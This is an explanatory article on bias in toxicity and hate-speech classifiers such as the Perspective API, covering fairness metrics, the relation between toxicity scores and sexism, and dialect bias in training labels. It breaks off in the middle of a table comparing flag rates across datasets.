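# Bias in hate-speech and toxicity classifiers, and how toxicity scores relate to sexism

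## What toxicity classifiers do and what counts as sexism

A toxicity classifier is a program that gives a piece of text a toxicity score, a number from 0 to 1 meant to show how likely readers are to find the text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. News sites and forums use the scores to decide which comments to publish, hold back or show to a moderator. Researchers use them to measure how hostile online discussion is, and AI companies use them to filter the text they train language models on.

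Since 2017 researchers have found that these programs flag harmless text that names a minority group or comes from its members, and miss contempt for women when the writer expresses it politely or indirectly. Both errors matter when someone uses a toxicity score as a sign of sexism, which here means prejudice, stereotyping or discrimination on the basis of sex. Whether a high score correlates with people's judgments of sexism depends partly on how the classifiers work and partly on what counts as sexism.

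### From a comment to a decision

Toxicity classifiers learn from thousands of comments labelled by annotators, who are often paid crowd workers. The best-known classifier is the Perspective API, a free service that scores comments sent to it by other programs. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, opened it in 2017. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reconstructs how Jigsaw made its labels. At least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into a single label.

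A model then learns to predict the labels. In the version Rieder and Skop describe, the software first turned each word into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. Training then adjusted a neural network until its output matched the annotators' labels as closely as possible. Nobody writes rules for what is harmful, so the model learns whatever patterns connect words to labels, including unintended ones.

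The model gives each new comment a score, usually read as the likelihood that a reader will find the comment toxic. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* gives an example: if seven out of ten people call a comment toxic, a system might predict a 70% likelihood that someone will find it so. Read this way, the score measures how widely readers would object, not how badly the comment might hurt. A crude remark that everyone objects to can score higher than a more hurtful one that readers disagree about. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reading doesn't hold for Perspective, because Jigsaw scaled the scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real forum. A Perspective score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that eight readers in ten would object.

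The last step is to apply a threshold, the score above which a site treats a text as toxic. The Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, an add-on for news sites' comment software, warns the writer and rejects the comment if its score is above 0.8, the default threshold. Other sites respond more mildly. The Spanish newspaper El País alerts people before they post, and the comment service Disqus shows moderators a tag. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, advises against moderating by score alone because "the models make too many errors".

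The documentation of Votta's *peRspective* (2019), a package for sending texts to the service, prints some scores from 2021 that illustrate both kinds of error. "What the hell is going on?" got 0.61, and "Annoying and irrelevant! I'd rather watch the paint drying on the wall!" got 0.35. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the first, a harmless question (a false positive), and pass the second, which is plainly rude to the commenter it answers (a false negative). Raising the threshold to 0.7 would clear the question but still pass the insult, while lowering it to 0.3 would flag both. No threshold gets both right, because the classifier scored the question higher than the insult.

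### The Perspective API

Rieder and Skop trace Perspective to a meeting between Jigsaw's staff and targets of Gamergate, an online campaign of abuse against women in the video game world. The staff came away believing that abuse silences people. When Perspective launched in February 2017, its model had learned from hundreds of thousands of labelled comments, according to Campus Technology's *Google Debuts Troll-Fighting AI Tool to Moderate Online Comments* (2017). The service later grew to support 18 languages and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 academic papers that use or study it.

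Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Besides toxicity, Jigsaw's service has separate scores, or attributes, for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, threat, identity attack and sexually explicit language. Each attribute has a definition about a line long. An identity attack, for instance, is a negative or hateful comment that targets someone because of their identity.

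None of the attributes is specifically for sexism. Identity attack comes closest and seems to cover open hostility to women, but its definition doesn't obviously include stereotypes that sound like praise. An experimental attribute called flirtation covers pick-up lines and compliments on appearance. Women may well find some of these sexist, though perhaps not all.

The public definition also differs from the one annotators used to label comments. Under the public definition, a comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away. Rieder and Skop quote the annotators' instructions, which described a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion", so either condition was enough. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the model learned from labels that do not match the definition its users read.

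The "or" in the annotation instructions could matter a good deal for sexism. A courteous remark that women would be happier leaving politics to men is not rudely worded, but some would call the thought disrespectful, and it might well make a woman leave the conversation. An annotator following the instructions therefore had grounds to label it toxic. Whether annotators did so would depend on who they were and whom they pictured leaving, and Jigsaw did not publish their demographics.

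Hartmann and colleagues also dispute that toxicity generally drives people away, arguing that the same content can repel some readers and engage others. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, which suggests that the posts had been holding their attention. This is a fair objection to the claim that toxicity always drives people away. It is a weaker objection to the original worry, because the targets of abuse can stop posting even if the audience stays. Jigsaw's own evidence was a Pew Research Center survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had decided not to post something after seeing someone else harassed.

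Perspective receives no information about who wrote a comment, to whom, or in reply to what, so a slur that two friends use affectionately gets the same score as the same words from a stranger. This is a serious limitation for detecting sexism, because "You should smile more" can be ordinary direction from a photographer but sexist from a manager in a performance review. Jigsaw's *Research* page summarises a 2020 study which found that a significant subset of toxicity labels can flip when human annotators do not see the surrounding conversation. However, giving classifiers that context did not seem to improve them.

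### The closure and the replacements

Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and reduced demand for a standalone tool, and it offers no direct help with migration. After that date, nobody will be able to score new texts with Perspective or repeat old measurements. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers can still study how it scored those texts.

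Some users will move to Detoxify, an open-source classifier that anyone can download and run. Maiorova and Hadi P, who tried it on political content from TikTok, report that it was trained on more than 1.8 million labelled comments. Those comments came from Jigsaw's public competitions, so switching to Detoxify changes who runs the classifier but largely keeps the same idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, Detoxify tends to score swearing as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent.

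OpenAI offers a free moderation endpoint, an online service that checks text against thirteen fixed categories. Its users still depend on one company, since OpenAI can change the model behind the name without their knowing. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models with downloadable weights, and the operator gives them a written policy along with the text to judge. General-purpose language models can do the same job, and using one is the advice given to sites losing Perspective on the support forum of Discourse, a maker of forum software.

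A written policy could name sexism, including the polite kind, an option Perspective never gave its users. But whoever writes the prompt then chooses the definition, so two studies that report "toxicity" from the same model may have measured different things. Readers can tell only if both studies publish their prompts.

### Toxicity, hate speech and sexism

Toxicity is mainly about a comment's tone and its effect on a conversation. Hate speech attacks people because of a protected characteristic such as sex, race or religion. It can be polite, but it needs such a target, so "you are an idiot" is toxic without being hate speech. Researchers do not separate these terms very well. *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments* (2023), a review of 23 papers, found that the definitions annotators work from overlap heavily.

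Sexism doesn't fit neatly into either category. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, note that researchers in the field treat sexism as a subset of hate speech and often study it alongside other forms of aggression. That approach works for misogyny (hatred of or hostility to women) but works poorly for much else that psychologists count as sexism.

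The psychologists' account goes back to Glick and Fiske (1996), in *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory*, which argued that sexism is a mixture of two attitudes. Hostile sexism is open antipathy towards women. Benevolent sexism feels positive to the person who holds it, but treats women as weaker, or as in need of protection. In Glick and Fiske's *Hostile and benevolent sexism* (1997), the two attitudes mirror each other on three points:

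- On power, the hostile view is that men should dominate women, and the benevolent view is that men should protect them.
- On the differences between the sexes, the one runs women down and the other idealises them.
- On sexuality, the one is hostile to women as partners and the other prizes intimacy with them.

The inventory is a questionnaire on which people rate how much they agree with a series of statements. In Carepatron's copy of the scale, *Ambivalent Sexism Inventory*, one of the benevolent items is "Women should be cherished and protected by men."

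Glick and Fiske had a statistical reason for counting benevolent attitudes as sexism, though many people would take them for good manners. Across six studies with 2,250 respondents, people who agreed with the flattering statements about women tended to agree with the hostile ones as well. High hostile scores went with negative attitudes to women and negative stereotypes. High benevolent scores went with positive attitudes and stereotypes, but only among men who were not students. Bareket and Fiske, who later reviewed 654 studies, compare benevolent and hostile sexism to a carrot and a stick. They connect hostile sexism with violence against women and blocked promotions. They connect benevolent sexism with safer and simpler assignments at work, with partners who decide where a woman may go or what she may wear, and with women's doubts about their own ability.

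The theory needs some care when used to classify texts, because the inventory measures people's attitudes, and a single sentence is only weak evidence of its writer's attitudes. Hostile sexism also need not be rude. The hostile half of the inventory includes the statement that most women fail to appreciate all that men do for them, which contains no insult or swear word. A toxicity classifier may therefore miss some hostile sexism as well as the benevolent kind.

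A more useful distinction for texts is between sexist content and sexist phrasing. Content is what a text claims or implies about women or men, and phrasing is how the writer puts it. "Women are too emotional to run a company" has sexist content in civil words. "Pipe down, sweetheart, the offside rule hasn't changed" is sexist in how it addresses the woman, but it makes no general claim about women. Stańczak and Augenstein report a related division between structural bias, which is in how a sentence is built (using "he" for any doctor, say), and contextual bias, which a reader recognises from tone, word choice and background knowledge. The two divisions do not match exactly, because contextual bias includes both tone, which is part of phrasing, and stereotype, which is part of content. Researchers have since tested the split between content and phrasing against human labels.

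Toxicity and sexism can therefore occur together or apart. The examples in the table below are invented and sorted by ordinary judgement, not by any classifier's score.

| | Sexist | Not sexist |
|---|---|---|
| **Toxic** | "Women drivers are idiots." | "Whoever parked here is an idiot." |
| **Not toxic** | "A lady shouldn't have to drive at night. That's her husband's job." | "My sister drives a night bus." |

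A classifier that predicted rudeness perfectly would correctly give the remark about the lady a low score. If someone uses the scores to look for sexism, however, that remark becomes a false negative and the complaint about parking becomes a false positive. How well toxicity scores track sexism therefore depends on the mix of texts as well as on the quality of the classifier. On a gaming forum where most of the sexism is abusive, even a mediocre classifier may seem to detect sexism fairly well. In written performance reviews, where nearly all of the sexism would be courteous, a perfect toxicity classifier would find almost none of it.

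## How unequal errors are measured

Researchers test whether a toxicity classifier makes more mistakes about some groups than others by running it on texts that people have already labelled and counting the errors for each group. The group is nearly always the one a text mentions, not the one its author belongs to, because comment datasets rarely record anything about authors. An error gap for women in these studies therefore usually means a gap for texts that mention women, whoever wrote them.

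### Error rates and equality differences

Once a site sets a threshold, the classifier either flags a text or passes it, and its mistakes come down to two rates:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of harmless texts it flags, divided by all harmless texts.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the number of toxic texts it passes, divided by all toxic texts. The remainder, 1 − FNR, is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of toxic texts it catches.

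Researchers at Jigsaw turned these rates into a measure of bias. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, count a model as biased if it performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. They take the error rate for each term, measure its distance from the rate on the whole test set, and add up the distances:

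False positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

False negative equality difference = Σₜ |FNR − FNRₜ|

Here FPRₜ is the false positive rate among texts containing the term t, and Σₜ means a sum over all the terms. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of harmless texts overall, but 30% of those containing "gay", 8% of those containing "woman" and 4% of those containing "Christian". The distances from the overall rate are 0.20, 0.02 and 0.06, so the equality difference is 0.28. Because the formula uses absolute values, the lower rate for "Christian" adds to the total just as the higher rate for "gay" does. The separate rates are needed to see which group is treated worse.

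The sum also grows with the number of terms. Dixon and colleagues, who built the measure for an experiment on training data, report a false positive equality difference of 74.13 for their baseline model. Each distance is at most 1 and they used about fifty terms, so a single model could score at most about 50. The figure is apparently the total over ten training runs. Dividing it by the number of terms and runs gives an average gap of about 15 percentage points, which is much easier to interpret.

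Small groups can make a classifier look biased when it isn't. If two groups have the same underlying false positive rate of 10%, but the test has only twenty harmless texts about each, the classifier might by chance flag one text about the first group and three about the second, giving measured rates of 5% and 15%. These deviations would cancel out in an ordinary average, but taking absolute values makes both look like bias. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) prove that this makes the average absolute gap across groups come out too high, especially when groups are small. They propose a variance measure that subtracts the noise. On a standard income dataset, their correction made apparently significant gaps between groups insignificant. Dixon and colleagues' test is less affected because it has roughly 1,500 sentences for each term.

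Both equality differences depend on the threshold for flagging a comment. Dixon and colleagues used the threshold at which false positive and false negative rates were equal on a general test set. A site that flags comments at 0.8 could see quite different gaps from the same scores.

### Measures without a threshold

AUC, short for "area under the curve", avoids choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals a simple probability:

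AUC = P(a random harmless text scores below a random toxic text)

An AUC of 1 means that every harmless text scores below every toxic one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) adapts AUC to groups. It splits the test set into texts about a group and all other texts, called the background, and compares harmless texts from one part with toxic texts from the other. In the table, G⁻ and G⁺ are the harmless and toxic texts about the group, and B⁻ and B⁺ are the harmless and toxic background texts.

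| Measure | Formula | A low value warns of |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | P(G⁻ scores below G⁺) | Confusion between harmless and toxic texts about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | P(G⁻ scores below B⁺) | False positives about the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | P(B⁻ scores below G⁺) | False negatives about the group |

"Positive" here means toxic. An invented set of eight texts shows how the measures come apart:

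| | Scores of harmless texts | Scores of toxic texts |
|---|---|---|
| About the group | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.9 |
| Background | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.45, 0.7 |

Within the group, both harmless texts score below both toxic ones, so subgroup AUC is 1. BNSP is also 1, because the harmless background texts (0.1 and 0.2) score below the group's toxic texts (0.8 and 0.9). BPSN is 0.75, because one of its four pairs is in the wrong order. The group's harmless text at 0.5 scores above the toxic background text at 0.45. The classifier orders texts about the group correctly but scores them all too high relative to the other texts, so no single threshold can flag the toxic text at 0.45 and pass the harmless one at 0.5.

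An equality difference could miss this, depending on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, the classifier flags both harmless texts about the group and neither of the harmless background texts. At 0.6, it flags no harmless texts, so the false positive equality difference is zero.

The same fault was much worse in Perspective's first model. On made-up test sentences containing "homosexual", Borkan and colleagues found a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN of only 0.43, so a harmless sentence with that word was more likely than not to score higher than a toxic sentence without it. A later version raised BPSN to 0.91. For "female", both measures rounded to 1.0 in both versions, so there was no sign in this test that the word alone made harmless sentences look toxic.

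These three measures replaced pinned AUC, which Dixon and colleagues had proposed earlier. Pinned AUC mixes texts about a group with an equal number drawn from the whole test set and computes one AUC for the mixture. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), by the same team, showed that this score can change when the classifier does not. Deleting half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from the test set raised pinned AUC for that word from 0.87 to 0.91. This happens because pinned AUC is a weighted average of subgroup AUC, BPSN, BNSP and background AUC, and the weights shift with the share of toxic texts. In the eight-text example, pooling all the texts gives an AUC of 15/16, or 0.94, a high score that hides the one bad comparison.

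The newer measures have a blind spot of their own. If the two toxic background texts had scored 0.6 and 0.7, all three AUCs would be 1, yet harmless texts about the group would still outscore every other harmless text. Borkan and colleagues add the average equality gap for such cases. It compares texts that have the same label:

Average equality gap = ½ − P(a background text outscores a text about the group)

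A gap of zero means no overall tendency either way, and 0.5 means that every text about the group scores higher. For harmless sentences containing "homosexual", the gap fell only from 0.5 to 0.45 between Perspective's two versions, although BPSN more than doubled. A gap that large would matter to a site that sorts comments by score, though perhaps not to one with a single well-placed threshold.

All of the AUC measures depend on the order of scores, but sites act on the scores themselves, so a model's AUC can improve while its errors stay unequal. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained a classifier on public comments from Jigsaw's dataset, then trained another version that gave rarer groups more weight. For comments mentioning white people, BPSN rose from 0.78 to 0.88. But the reweighted model scored 3.8% of the harmless ones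 above 0.99, while the original scored none that high, and at a threshold of 0.5 the error rate for this group stayed about 20 points above the background's. For comments about women, BPSN rose from 0.88 to 0.94, meaning harmless ones became less likely to outscore toxic comments, but BNSP fell from 0.95 to 0.85, meaning toxic ones became easier to miss.

Surana also checked calibration (for example, whether about 80% of the texts scored 0.8 are toxic) and reports that the original model was worse calibrated for every group than for the background. That is plausible, but the size of the gap is doubtful. Calibration error averages absolute differences, so it has the noise problem that Lum and colleagues describe, and Surana compares 276 comments about white people with 18,217 background comments. Some gap would probably appear even if the model were equally well calibrated for both.

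### Why the parities conflict

A moderator may want a third kind of equality, where flags are equally likely to be correct whichever group the text mentions. This requires equal positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged texts that are toxic, across groups. Equal PPV conflicts with equal error rates whenever toxic texts make up a larger share of the texts about one group than of those about another.

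The proof came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica showed that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to get a high-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk score meant the same for both races. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true at once, because four quantities are tied together:

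FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

p is the base rate, which for a toxicity classifier is the share of texts about the group that are toxic. The equation follows from counting correct and wrong flags. Of N texts about the group, pN are toxic, and the classifier correctly flags TPR × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of harmless texts, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate.

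Suppose, then, that a classifier catches 70% of toxic texts about each of two groups, and that 80% of its flags are right for both. With 2,000 invented texts about each group, and base rates of 10% and 30%, the counts are:

| | Group A (p = 10%) | Group B (p = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts | 200 | 600 |
| Toxic texts caught | 140 | 420 |
| All flagged texts | 175 | 525 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 35 of 1,800 | 105 of 1,400 |
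| False positive rate | 1.9% | 7.5% |

People who write harmless texts about group B are almost four times as likely to be wrongly flagged, even though the classifier catches the same share of toxic texts about each group and its flags are correct equally often. Base rates this far apart are realistic. In the 1.8 million comments that Borkan and colleagues released, annotators labelled 8% of all comments toxic, compared with 14% of those mentioning women and 28% of those mentioning gay people.

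*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores without a threshold. Applied to toxicity, its three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for harmless cases in both groups, and the same average score for toxic cases in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

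A short derivation shows why. Let x be the average score of a group's harmless texts and y the average score of its toxic texts. If the scores are calibrated, the average over the whole group equals the base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). Two groups with different base rates can share the same x and y only if y is 1 and x is 0, and a classifier with those averages never makes a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that all three conditions can hold approximately only if one of the two exceptions approximately holds.

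Perspective's scores are not calibrated, so this theorem does not apply to them directly. Chouldechova's equation does, because it is arithmetic on counts and holds for any classifier with a threshold. The conflict is easy to overlook in a test like Dixon and colleagues', where half of the sentences for every term are toxic. All the parities can hold when base rates are equal, but they may no longer all hold when the same classifier is used on a real forum, where base rates may differ.

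### Whom each parity protects

Equal false positive rates protect speakers. Google's *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (2020) describes the aim as ensuring that a classifier is no more likely to remove safe comments from one group than from another. When the groups are those mentioned in the text, equal rates protect anyone who discusses the group, including members describing their own lives. Equal false negative rates protect the targets of abuse, because the classifier is then no more likely to miss abuse of one group than of another. Equal PPV mainly helps moderators, who can treat every flag alike.

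Equalizing some measures can make others much worse. If a site with the two invented groups held the false positive rate at 1.9% and PPV at 80% for both, it would catch only 18% of the toxic texts about group B instead of 70%. This would help speakers but harm targets, and many women online are both. The site could instead hold the false positive rate at 1.9% and the true positive rate at 70% for both groups, and let PPV differ. About 94% of flags on group B would then be right, against 80% for group A. Chouldechova thinks that letting PPV vary may be the best option in some cases. It seems the least harmful one here, though a given classifier may not separate toxic from non-toxic texts well enough to achieve these rates.

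Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that picking a parity is a choice of values, and that stating the parity only in mathematics hides that choice from the people it affects. Whichever parity a site picks, equal error rates can still be high. A classifier that misses 60% of the abuse aimed at each group has perfect false negative parity. The harm also depends on what the site does with the score. Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators review the highest-scoring comments first and then publish the acceptable ones, a classifier biased against the word "gay" would get harmless comments containing it published sooner.

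### When the label is the wrong concept

Every measure described so far treats the annotators' labels as the truth, so a "harmless" text is one that annotators labelled harmless. If the annotators were wrong, the error rates are unreliable too. Borkan and colleagues say that they assume reliable labels and that this "doesn't hold in all use cases". Even reliable labels can mislead if they answer a different question from the user's, as when toxicity labels are used to measure how well a classifier detects sexism.

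Jacobs and Wallach point out that nobody can observe a concept such as risk or toxicity directly, so researchers have to measure something else and assume that it stands in for the concept. COMPAS uses arrests as a stand-in for crimes, so it misses crimes that never lead to an arrest and counts false arrests. Its scores would agree well with those of another tool that also relies on arrests, but that agreement would not reveal the mistake. Hartmann and colleagues see the same circularity in how Perspective is tested. Toxicity benchmarks usually get their labels from the annotation scheme behind Perspective's training data, so a good result shows that the model follows the scheme, not that the scheme captures toxicity.

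Equal error rates therefore presuppose construct validity, meaning that a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach quote with approval the view that fairness at the upper layers is irrelevant if the foundations are unsound. This seems right for someone looking for sexism, but it goes a little far for toxicity, since a site that only wants to remove rude comments can still use equal error rates on rudeness labels.

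Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, calculate how much biased labels can distort measurements of fairness. Their examples come from criminal justice, but the formulas also apply to toxicity classifiers. In an invented set of 1,000 comments about women, annotators labelled 100 toxic. The classifier catches 70 of these, a false negative rate of 30%, and does equally well on comments about men. Now suppose that all 100 are sexist, and that another 60 are sexist but politely worded, so the annotators, who were judging rudeness, labelled them harmless. The classifier's false negative rate for sexism is then between 19%, if it flagged all 60, and 56%, if it flagged none of them. The polite wording makes the upper end much more likely.

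Measured against the toxicity labels, the false negative rate would still be 30% for both groups, and each courteous comment that the classifier passed would count as a correct decision. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) compares errors on sentences that are identical except for the group they are about. This removes other differences between the texts, but somebody still has to decide which sentences count as hateful. To learn how often a classifier misses sexism, researchers need people to label the texts for sexism.

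## How training data makes identity words and dialect look toxic

Some of the first evidence that toxicity classifiers make unequal errors came from people who typed harmless sentences into Perspective in 2017. Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reported a score of 0.87 for "I am a gay black woman", while "I am a man" got one of the lowest scores. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, tested sentences that mentioned several disabilities, and "I am a woman who is deaf" scored highest. ConceptNet's blog post *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google* (2017) reported 0.29 for "Let's go get Mexican food" and 0.09 for the same sentence about Italian food.

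People picked these sentences by hand, so the scores don't measure how often Perspective made such mistakes on real comments. But none of the sentences contains a rude word, so the high scores must have come from something else the model had learned.

### How a word gets its weight

The simplest kind of classifier looks only at which words a comment contains. It gives each word a weight, adds the weights up, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. The usual penalty for one comment is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the comment's actual label, so the penalty is largest when the model is confident and wrong.

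Suppose the training set has 10,000 comments, and annotators labelled 1,000 of them toxic. The word "gay" appears in 50:

| | Toxic | Harmless | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "gay" | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Does not contain "gay" | 970 | 8,980 | 9.7% |

If the model ignored the word, its best score for each of the 50 comments would be 0.1, the toxic share of the whole set. The loss would then be about 69 on the toxic comments and 2 on the harmless ones, or 71 in total. If the model scores all 50 at 0.6 instead, the loss is about 15 on the toxic comments and 18 on the harmless ones. The loss on the harmless comments rises almost ninefold, but the total falls by more than half, so training adjusts the weights toward the higher score.

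In logistic regression, the standard model of this type, the weight is the difference between the log-odds of toxicity with the word and without it:

w = ln(30/20) − ln(970/8,980) ≈ 2.6

A weight of 2.6 multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by about 14. If "I" and "am" have weights near zero, "I am gay" scores 0.6, and a site with a threshold of 0.5 flags it. This can happen even if every label in the example is correct.

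*Google’s Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017) quotes a person familiar with Jigsaw who said that identity phrases scored high because the comments containing them often also contained swear words. This can only be part of the explanation, because a model that weighs all the words together could attribute the toxicity to the swear words. "Gay" keeps a large weight when the abuse has no other marker, as in "that's so gay", or when it appears with swear words so often that the model cannot separate their effects.

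A neural network can use context, so in principle it could learn that "gay" is harmless in some sentences and an insult in others. Dixon and colleagues point out that training doesn't push the network to make this distinction when the data contains too few harmless examples.

### Adding harmless text

The invented counts match the frequencies that Dixon and colleagues found for "gay" in comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The last column below is a rough estimate based on their rounded frequencies and the share of comments (9.6%) that annotators labelled toxic in a test sample from the same source.

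| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied toxic share of comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |

Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a page for software developers, makes the stronger claim that most of Perspective's training comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were toxic, and that the labels were correct. The Wikipedia frequencies don't support this for terms like "black" and "muslim", though Perspective may have learned from other comments as well. A word can gain weight even if most comments containing it are not toxic, as long as they are toxic more often than the rest. On these numbers "feminist" should have gained almost none,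 and the published list has no figures for "woman" or "female".

Dixon and colleagues then tested whether the imbalance caused the errors. They trained a neural network on 127,820 talk-page comments and tested it on 77,000 sentences made by inserting 51 identity terms into templates. Half the sentences were harmless, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", and half were toxic, such as "I hate all [term]".

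They trained a second version with 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most skewed terms, enough to bring each term's toxic share down to the average. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and a short harmless sentence such as "I am gay" might otherwise still have resembled them. They assumed that encyclopedia text was harmless, and a check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were. In the invented example, adding 250 harmless comments containing "gay" would bring the count to 30 toxic and 270 harmless, and the word's weight would drop almost to zero.

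A third version got 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles, in case any clean text would help. The researchers trained each version ten times.

| | Original | Random text added | Balancing text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality difference for false positives | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Equality difference for false negatives | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

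Averaged over terms and training runs, the gap in false positive rates fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10. The random text did not reduce it. This is good evidence that the shortage of harmless examples was one cause of the errors, and the fix barely reduced accuracy on ordinary comments. Still, about 70% of the gap remained, possibly because encyclopedia articles rarely contain sentences like "I am gay". The network may have learned that the word is harmless in formal prose without learning much about conversation.

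Balancing also requires knowing which words to balance, and they need not be identity terms. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined a popular set of tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labelled as racist, sexist or neither. Many of the sexist tweets were about whether women should commentate on football. A classifier trained on the set flagged 70% of 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport, although at most 5% were abusive. Two accounts had also written more than 70% of the sexist tweets. A classifier could therefore score well on this dataset by recognising a topic and two people's writing styles, even if it was poor at detecting sexism.

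### Dialect

A skewed mix of comments can make "gay" look toxic even if every label is right, but with dialect the labels themselves may be wrong. African American English (AAE) is a dialect spoken by many Black Americans and some other people. Some of its ordinary expressions look rude to outsiders. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as "I saw him yesterday". Perspective scored the AAE version 0.95 and the other 0.06.

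Tweets aren't labelled by dialect, so researchers have to infer it. Sap and colleagues used a statistical model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built in 2016 from about 60 million tweets with known locations. The model uses census figures for the neighbourhoods the tweets came from to learn which words are associated with each racial or ethnic group, then estimates how likely a tweet is to be in AAE or in white-aligned English.

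Sap and colleagues applied it to two datasets labelled by crowd workers. The Davidson dataset has about 25,000 tweets marked as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the Founta dataset has about 100,000 marked as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. In both, tweets that looked more like AAE were more likely to have a bad label, with a correlation of 0.42 for "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and 0.36 for "abusive" in the Founta dataset.

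Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The one trained on the Davidson data wrongly labeled 46.3% of the remaining AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. The Founta classifier's corresponding rates for the label "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%.

Oddly, the Davidson classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%). Both facts can hold only if annotators had called at least 88% of the AAE test tweets offensive. A model trained on data like that can keep its loss low by treating the dialect as a sign of offence, even if it mislabels some of the few inoffensive tweets.

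Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators were misreading African American English (AAE) in an experiment with 1,351 tweets and three separate groups of crowd workers. The first group saw only the tweet, the second also saw its inferred dialect, and the third also saw the author's likely race. When asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone, the first group answered "yes" 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the group told the dialect and 30.1% for the group told the race. Only the information about race made a statistically significant difference to whether workers said a tweet offended them personally.

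So the labels depend partly on what annotators know about the speaker. The experiment gives weaker evidence about which labels are right. The researchers told the better-informed groups that certain words "are considered harmless in African American English", which came close to giving them the answer. About three quarters of the annotators were white, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced.

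Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, looked for the same pattern in five Twitter datasets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They trained a logistic regression classifier on each dataset, using counts of words and short phrases. They then ran the classifiers on tweets by people who mostly wrote in AAE ("black-aligned") or in white-aligned English, again using the 2016 model to identify dialect. The table shows one label from each dataset.

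| Training dataset | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

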